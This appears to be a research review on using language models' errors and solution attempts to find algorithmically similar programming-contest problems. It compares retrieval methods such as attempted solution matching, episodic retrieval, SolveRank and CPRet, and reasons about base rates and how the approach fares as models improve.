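Knowing which wrong option a model chose increased the information that an average question gave about its skill by 101%, which would reduce the standard error of a skill estimate by about 30%. Wrong answers are clearly not random. Even when Fei and colleagues ranked models using only the wrong answers, the ranking had a correlation of 0.943 with the one based on all answers.

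But this information is only about overall skill, because the statistical model gives each language model a single ability score, θ. Stronger and weaker language models tend to choose different wrong options, but this doesn't show that a language model which makes an error on one question will make the same error on a related one. Fei and colleagues leave statistical models with several ability scores to future work.

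Wrong options could be more useful if each matched the answer from a particular method. A multiple-choice version of the bag problem could include 13, the answer from greedy packing, and a version of the adverts problem could include 90. Researchers could then test whether models that choose 13 also tend to choose 90, after allowing for skill. They would have to shuffle the options, because a preference for one letter could produce the same result. They would also need to choose numbers that give a different answer for each method, since ranking the bag items by value alone also gives 13.

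### What similar research on students found

Educational researchers have long used students' results to find related questions. In *Measuring Similarity of Educational Items Using Data on Learners' Performance*, Řihák and Pelánek tested this method on simulated students, so they knew which questions tested the same skill. Each skill had 20 questions, and a student's ability in one skill was independent of their ability in the others.

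They improved the results by adding a second step. Instead of using only the correlation between two questions, they compared each question's correlations with all the others. Two knapsack problems, for example, should both correlate with other knapsack problems and not with route problems, even if chance has made the correlation between the two of them low. With this step, the recovered groups agreed with the true ones as follows, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance:

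| Students | Skills | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5 | 0.45 |
| 100 | 5 | 0.80 |
| 200 | 5 | 0.98 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.67 |

The method can work with a few hundred students, even though two medium-difficulty questions that share a skill have a correlation of only about 0.17 in such a simulation. But these conditions are much easier than those for language models, because the groups are large and there is no overall skill to create false links. On real Czech grammar exercises, which the researchers had sorted by rule into seven groups, the best agreement was 0.43.

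In *Experimental Evaluation of Similarity Measures for Educational Items*, Čechák and Pelánek (2021) used more than 10 million answers to English grammar questions and found that results varied significantly between areas of knowledge and depended on the amount of data. Success on one kind of question is therefore weak evidence that the method will work on another.

The closest comparison with contest problems comes from *Measuring Item Similarity in Introductory Programming* (Pelánek, Effenberger and colleagues, 2018), which covers beginners' exercises in Python and in a robot-programming game. Most students eventually solve such exercises, so the researchers correlated solving times rather than success. They then split the students in half and checked whether both halves showed the same exercises to be similar. The correlation between the halves was 0.54 for Python and 0.28 for the robot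 game. It rose above 0.8 when they kept only exercises with at least 400 solutions.

They also measured similarity by comparing the programs that solve the exercises, and this measure had a correlation of only 0.2 to 0.4 with similarity based on students' times. Noise in the times lowers the correlation, but a standard correction for it would raise the correlation to about 0.6 at most. The two measures therefore seem to capture partly different things. For example, two exercises can take the same students a long time because both are tedious or badly explained, even if their solutions have little in common.

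Pelánek and colleagues recommend measuring similarity from solutions by default, because solutions are nearly always available and don't require much student data. That advice probably applies even more to language models. Results from 400 models would be less informative than results from 400 students if many of the models were adapted from the same original, whereas a single model can attempt every problem in a collection.

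## Finding related problems in practice, and how much a shared error proves

Once a model has attempted every problem in a collection, people can use the attempts to search the collection, usually to find a solved problem that will help the model with a new one. Attempted solution matching (ASM) seems to find slightly better examples than an older method, but it led by only four problems out of 307. If a search relied on one common error, most of its matches in a large collection would be false, because few pairs of problems are similar. Strong models also make fewer errors to compare.

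### Examples for models and exercises for learners

When a model repeatedly uses a greedy method on the hiker's bag problem, its prompt can include the advert problem with a correct dynamic programming solution. The model can then adapt that solution instead of finding the method by itself. Adding a related solved problem is a form of retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program searches a collection for useful text and adds it to the prompt.

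Contest organisers look for related problems too, because a contestant who has already solved a near-copy of a new problem has an unfair advantage. Learners usually want to practise a technique in a new setting, so someone who has just solved the bag problem might try the adverts problem next.

A learner could also benefit from an unrelated problem where the same mistake leads to a poor answer. Someone who packs greedily might try planning a short tour of several towns, where always going to the nearest town can produce a long route. The two problems need different algorithms, but taking the best-looking option at each step can fail on both. A shared error may therefore be useful for teaching even when it doesn't reveal a shared algorithm.

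### Searching with a first attempt

Shi, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Can Language Models Solve Olympiad Programming?*, collected 307 problems from the USA Computing Olympiad, a contest with four levels of difficulty. They proposed episodic retrieval, which imitates a person remembering problems they have solved before:

1. The model writes a first solution in English and code, which nobody tests.
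2. The problem statement and this attempt together become a search query.
3. BM25, the word-matching formula that Li and Mooney also used, compares the query with the other 306 problems. Each of these comes with its statement, a human explanation and a correct program.
4. The model reads the best match or matches, including the solutions, and attempts its own problem again.

GPT-4 solved 8.7% of the problems without examples and 14.3% with two retrieved examples. GPT-3.5 went from 0.6% to 5.5% with one.

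The search query includes the model's attempt because a problem statement rarely names the algorithm needed to solve it. In one case, GPT-4's first program for "Milk Routing" had many small bugs. The search found "Milk Pumping", which needs the same shortest-path algorithm, and GPT-4 solved "Milk Routing" after borrowing much of the structure of the "Milk Pumping" solution. But both problems are about milk, so a search using the statement alone might have found the same example.

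A search based on a model's attempt could return the wrong problems if the attempt uses the wrong method. GPT-4 wrote a faulty dynamic programming solution to a problem about buying subscriptions as cheaply as possible, when it only needed to sort the days and go through them once. A query containing that attempt would favour human solutions that use dynamic programming, and those could make the model more likely to repeat its mistake. Similarly, a greedy attempt at the hiker's bag looks more like the correct program for flour, oil and rice than like the correct program for the adverts.

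ASM is meant to avoid this by comparing the greedy attempt at the bag problem with the model's own attempt at the adverts problem, which may also be greedy.

However, wrong attempts don't seem to have done much harm on average. GPT-4 failed more than 90% of these problems without help, so most of its queries must have contained a faulty attempt. It solved about 27 problems without any examples, 41 when Shi and colleagues searched for examples with the problem statement alone, 44 when they added the attempted program, and 46 when they also added the English explanation. The statement therefore accounts for most of the gain.

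Some of that gain comes from surface similarity, because the contest sometimes reuses a setting for problems with different algorithms. Of the problems GPT-4 solved only with retrieved examples, a third had at least one example with the same setting. A familiar setting can help a model get awkward details right even if the algorithm is different.

### Testing ASM on the same 307 problems

Li and Mooney repeated the experiment with two newer models, giving them one example per problem and changing how they chose it. They report percentages, which correspond to these numbers of solved problems:

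| How they chose the example | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| No example | 29 (9.4%) | 53 (17.3%) |
| At random | 32 (10.4%) | 55 (17.9%) |
| Similar statement | 35 (11.4%) | 52 (16.9%) |
| Episodic retrieval | 38 (12.4%) | 57 (18.6%) |
| ASM with English attempts | 42 (13.7%) | 59 (19.2%) |
| ASM with programs | 40 (13.0%) | 61 (19.9%) |

With each model, the better version of ASM solves four more problems than episodic retrieval. Whether chance could explain this gap depends on how many problems only one of the two methods solved, and Li and Mooney do not report that number. In the best case for ASM, it solved everything that episodic retrieval did and four more. Even then, if the methods were equally good, all four extra problems would go to the same method one time in eight. If instead ten problems were solved only by ASM and six only by episodic retrieval, a gap of at least four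 in either direction would occur by chance almost half the time.

ASM's lead over random examples is larger, at ten problems for GPT-4o-mini and six for GPT-4o. This is better evidence that the choice of example matters, but it isn't conclusive. For instance, if a model solved 20 problems only with ASM and ten only with random examples, chance alone would produce a gap that large about 10% of the time.

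Other choices in the set-up matter at least as much. When Shi and colleagues gave GPT-4 four examples instead of two, it solved 38 problems, down from 44. When they gave it examples and also let it run its programs on the sample tests and correct them, it solved 62.

Both versions of ASM beat episodic retrieval with both models. ASM also doesn't need human solutions to find a match, and the model has to attempt each problem in the collection only once. BM25 can then search the stored attempts with little compute. When a model makes the comparison itself, as in the main AlgoSimBench experiment, all the candidates have to fit in its prompt.

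The result also suggests that failed attempts can help find useful examples. GPT-4o-mini solves 9.4% of these problems unaided, so if its failures were independent, both attempts would be wrong in about 82% of the pairs that ASM compares. But a failed attempt can still name the right algorithm, and Li and Mooney do not report how many of the 42 solved problems began with a wrong method, so we can't tell whether repeated mistakes helped.

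### Training a search on rewritten problems

A search program can also learn to recognise similar problems without using any attempts to solve them. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained one called SolveRank in *Beyond the Surface*. DeepSeek-R1 wrote five new versions of each training problem, changing the story but keeping the solution, and GPT-4o checked that the solution was the same.

SolveRank is an embedding model. Let *s*₊ be a problem's similarity to one of its rewrites, and let *s*ⱼ be its similarity to each of 25 other problems. Training reduces

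−ln[exp(*s*₊/τ) / (exp(*s*₊/τ) + Σ exp(*s*ⱼ/τ))],

where τ controls how much the closest of the other problems count. This is small when the rewrite is much more similar than any of the 25. Five of these are the problems whose wording BM25 finds most similar, so SolveRank learns to reject lookalikes. Some of the five may also share the algorithm, in which case the training teaches it to reject a good match.

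SolveRank ranked a rewrite first 68% of the time, compared with 13% for BM25. But the test used rewrites of training problems, made in the same way as SolveRank's training examples, so it doesn't show how well SolveRank finds similar problems written by different people.

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the examples help models solve 342 contest problems. Their percentages for GPT-4o correspond to these numbers:

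| Difficulty rating | Problems | No example | Random | BM25 | SolveRank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1400 | 222 | 178 | 161 | 166 | 171 |
| 1400 to 2000 | 84 | 31 | 36 | 38 | 37 |
| Above 2000 | 36 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Total | 342 | 214 | 201 | 208 | 214 |

Zhang and colleagues emphasise the problems rated above 1400, where GPT-4o solved 36 without examples, 40 with random examples, 42 with BM25 and 43 with SolveRank. SolveRank's better ranking therefore made almost no difference on these problems. On the easier problems, GPT-4o solved fewer with every kind of example than with none, and its overall total with SolveRank was the same as without examples.

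They also looked at problems that a model failed with SolveRank's examples but solved with examples from another search method. Many involved greedy methods or careful simulation of a process. For such problems, they suggest, an example with a similar scenario helps more than one with a similar underlying structure.

### Finding duplicates that people have noticed

Deng, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *CPRet*, used pairs of real problems instead of rewrites. After a contest, participants often point out online that a new problem resembles an old one. The researchers collected about 5,000 such discussions, and experienced programmers confirmed around 700 pairs of duplicates. They recognised three levels of duplication:

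- In an exact match, a correct program for one problem also solves the other.
- In a near match, the program needs only minor edits.
- In a method match, the main idea is the same but the code differs.

Only the last comes close to algorithmic similarity in general. Even then, the resemblance was strong enough for someone to notice and mention it.

The test has 168 problems whose duplicates are somewhere in a collection of about 10,900. A search scores 1 if it ranks the duplicate first, 0.63 if second, 0.5 if third, and 0 if it leaves it out of the top ten. (The calculation is slightly different for problems with several duplicates.) Deng and colleagues took two existing search models and trained each in two stages, first to match problem statements with correct programs and then to match related statements. Average scores, multiplied by 100, were:

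| Search model | Finding duplicates | Finding a correct program |
|---|---|---|
| SFR-Embedding-Code-2B | 45.3 | 39.6 |
| After training on programs | 38.7 | 70.4 |
| After training on related statements | 60.1 | 56.5 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-4B | 56.6 | 66.6 |
| After training on programs | 41.1 | 86.2 |
| After training on related statements | 74.3 | 80.8 |

Training on programs made both models much better at finding solutions but worse at finding duplicates. So learning which programs solve a problem doesn't automatically teach a search model which problems are alike. This may be partly because the training treats every other problem in a batch as a non-match, even if the same method solves it.

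During training, Deng and colleagues also hid random parts of the statements, including input limits, so that the models would not rely on formatting. Hiding the limits has a drawback, because a limit can determine which algorithm is needed. The hiker's problem with weights in grams, for example, differs from the version in micrograms only in its input limit.

Embedding models did very badly on problem statements in AlgoSimBench, but Li and Mooney did not test the much stronger models in the table. The SFR model in that test has 400 million parameters and scores only 19.4 at finding duplicates. AlgoSimBench also uses deliberately misleading lookalikes, so comparing attempts probably has a smaller advantage in an ordinary collection.

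### Searching with statements alone

Baggio, Lunardi and colleagues (2026) tested this simpler approach on an ordinary collection in *Assessing the Impact of Retrieval-Augmented Generation on Algorithmic Problem-Solving*. They used a small general-purpose embedding model to compare each new problem statement with 13,328 older ones, and gave the solver up to three similar problems with solutions. They found a close enough match for 81 of 165 test problems and gave those 81 to six models, the newest from early 2025.

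On average, the models solved 17.9% of problems without examples (87 of 486 attempts), 17.3% with random examples (84) and 20.4% with similar ones (99). DeepSeek-R1, the strongest model, solved 50, 48 and 52 problems respectively. GPT-4o solved seven with random examples and seven with similar ones.

When given similar examples, DeepSeek-R1 did much better on number theory but worse on data structures and combinatorics. Baggio and colleagues suggest that one relevant example can reveal the trick a number theory problem depends on. But the model solved only two more problems in total with the examples than without them, so the results for each category may depend on one or two problems.

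The gain from similar statements is about as large as the gain from ASM, although the two experiments used different problems and models. If comparing errors adds anything to a good search of the statements, detecting it would take a larger test on the same problems.

### Why a match means less in a large collection

None of these experiments measures how often a shared error correctly identifies a similar problem. Suppose, for illustration, that a model has packed the hiker's bag greedily and makes the same mistake on 40% of similar problems and 10% of dissimilar ones.

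In a question with one similar problem and three dissimilar ones, suppose exactly one option shares the error. If the errors on the four options are independent, this can happen in two ways:

- The similar problem shares the error and the other three do not, with probability 0.4 × 0.9³, or 0.2916.
- One of the three dissimilar problems shares it and the remaining options do not, with probability 3 × 0.1 × 0.9² × 0.6, or 0.1458.

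When exactly one option matches, it is therefore the similar one with probability 0.2916/(0.2916 + 0.1458), or 67%. This happens in only 44% of questions. Someone who picked the match in those questions and guessed among the tied options in the rest would get about 45% of all questions right, close to the 43.7% that BM25 scored on English attempts in AlgoSimBench.

A large collection is much less favourable. Let π be the share of problems in it that are similar to the given one. If *s* and *d* are the chances that a similar and a dissimilar problem share the error, then the probability that a match is similar is

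π*s* / (π*s* + (1 − π)*d*).

When 1% of the problems are similar, the probability that a problem sharing the error is similar is 0.004/(0.004 + 0.099), or about 4%. Among 1,000 candidates, ten are similar and four of those share the error, but so do 99 of the 990 dissimilar problems. So only four of the 103 problems that share the error are similar.

The share may be lower than 1%. With labels as narrow as those in AlgoSimBench, it would be closer to 0.4%, and fewer than 2% of matches would be correct. A method could therefore do fairly well on four-option questions and still return mostly false matches when searching a whole collection.

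### Which errors would be more informative

With the invented rates, the error is only four times as common on similar problems as on dissimilar ones. For a match to be right half the time when 1% of problems are similar, this ratio must be 99. Rarer errors could reach it if they were specific enough to one kind of problem. All the rates here are invented:

| Error on the given problem | Similar problems that share it | Dissimilar problems that share it | Chance that a match is similar |
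|---|---|---|---|
| Unsuitable greedy method | 40% | 10% | 4% |
| Unsuitable greedy method that sorts by a ratio | 20% | 1% | 17% |
| Circle through three points instead of the smallest circle around them | 10% | 0.1% | 50% |
| Knapsack loop in the wrong direction | 5% | 0.01% | 83% |

Rarer errors give much better matches but find fewer of the similar problems. If ten of 1,000 candidates were similar, searching for the backwards loop would find an average of one similar problem every two searches, and many searches would find nothing. The method also requires the model to make the error on the given problem. Rarity alone is not enough to show that two problems are similar, because some rare mistakes can occur in any kind of program.

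Shared errors could still help in choosing from a shortlist. Suppose a search of the problem statements returns ten candidates, two of which are algorithmically similar to the original problem. A shared greedy error would then raise the chance that a candidate is similar from 20% to 50%. This assumes that the error is no more common among the dissimilar problems on the shortlist than among dissimilar problems in general. But the AlgoBench experiments showed that a familiar-looking statement can cause a model to use the wrong method, which would weaken the evidence.

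Combining several errors would also help. If two models each repeated a greedy error with the same invented rates, and their errors were independent, the ratio would rise from 4 to 16 and the chance of a correct match from 4% to 14%. Real models' errors are often correlated, so a second model would add less.

ASM uses more information than a yes-or-no match because it compares everything in the two attempts. Its matches also don't need to be certain, since one poor example may do little damage. But in the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, random examples reduced the number of easy problems GPT-4o solved from 178 to 161.

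### What happens as models improve

The models in these experiments are much weaker than the best systems of late 2026. Ginsburg (2026), in *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*, reports that a system based on Nemotron-3-Ultra-CC scored 535.4 out of 600 on the 2026 International Olympiad in Informatics problems, under the same limits on time, internet access and submissions as the contestants. A gold medal required 361.12. The best of nearly 400 human contestants scored 498.27, according to Global Times' *China tops medal table at International Olympiad in Informatics* (2026).

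As models improve, paired failures become rare faster than single failures do. If a model solves a share *p* of the problems and its failures are independent, it fails both problems in a pair with probability (1 − *p*)². For GPT-4o-mini on the olympiad problems, this is 82%. It would be 25% for a model that solves half the problems, and 1% for one that solves 90%. The 90% model would fail both the given problem and the correct option in only about four of AlgoSimBench's 402 questions. Failures tend to cluster on hard problems, so the real number might be somewhat higher.

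Final submissions may hide some of the system's earlier mistakes. Ginsburg's system uses GenCorrect, a method that repeatedly writes, evaluates and improves different solutions. On the 2025 olympiad, it raised a smaller model's score from 291 points to 468, so many of that model's solutions must have been faulty without the extra rounds. 网易's *冠军熬到109分钟才过的题，GPT 12分钟交对，Claude先写暴力验自己* (2026) describes a contest problem that the champion solved only after 109 minutes. A GPT model solved it in 12 minutes, and Claude first wrote a brute-force program to check its own answer. Researchers studying repeated mistakes in such systems may need to save the early drafts.

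ASM doesn't depend on errors. As a model improves, its attempts become more like correct solutions, so comparing them becomes more like comparing reference solutions. In AlgoSimBench, o3-mini already did slightly better with its own programs than with human ones. But ASM's supposed advantage over episodic retrieval also shrinks as models improve, because a correct first attempt is unlikely to mislead a search through human solutions.

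Collecting a weaker model's errors to search for related problems would make sense only if those errors revealed something that correct solutions didn't. There is little reason to expect this, because most models in AlgoSimBench identified similar problems more accurately with reference solutions than with their own programs.

The failures that remain may also be on problems with few closely related ones. Deng and colleagues took 388 contest problems published after September 2024 and measured how similar each was to its closest earlier problem. On average, models more often solved the problems that closely resembled an earlier one. The gap between cheaper and more expensive versions of o3-mini and o4-mini also nearly disappeared on the problems most similar to earlier ones. Difficulty may explain part of this, since easy problems were slightly more similar to old ones. But if the pattern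 holds for newer models, they will fail least often on problems that have many related problems to find.
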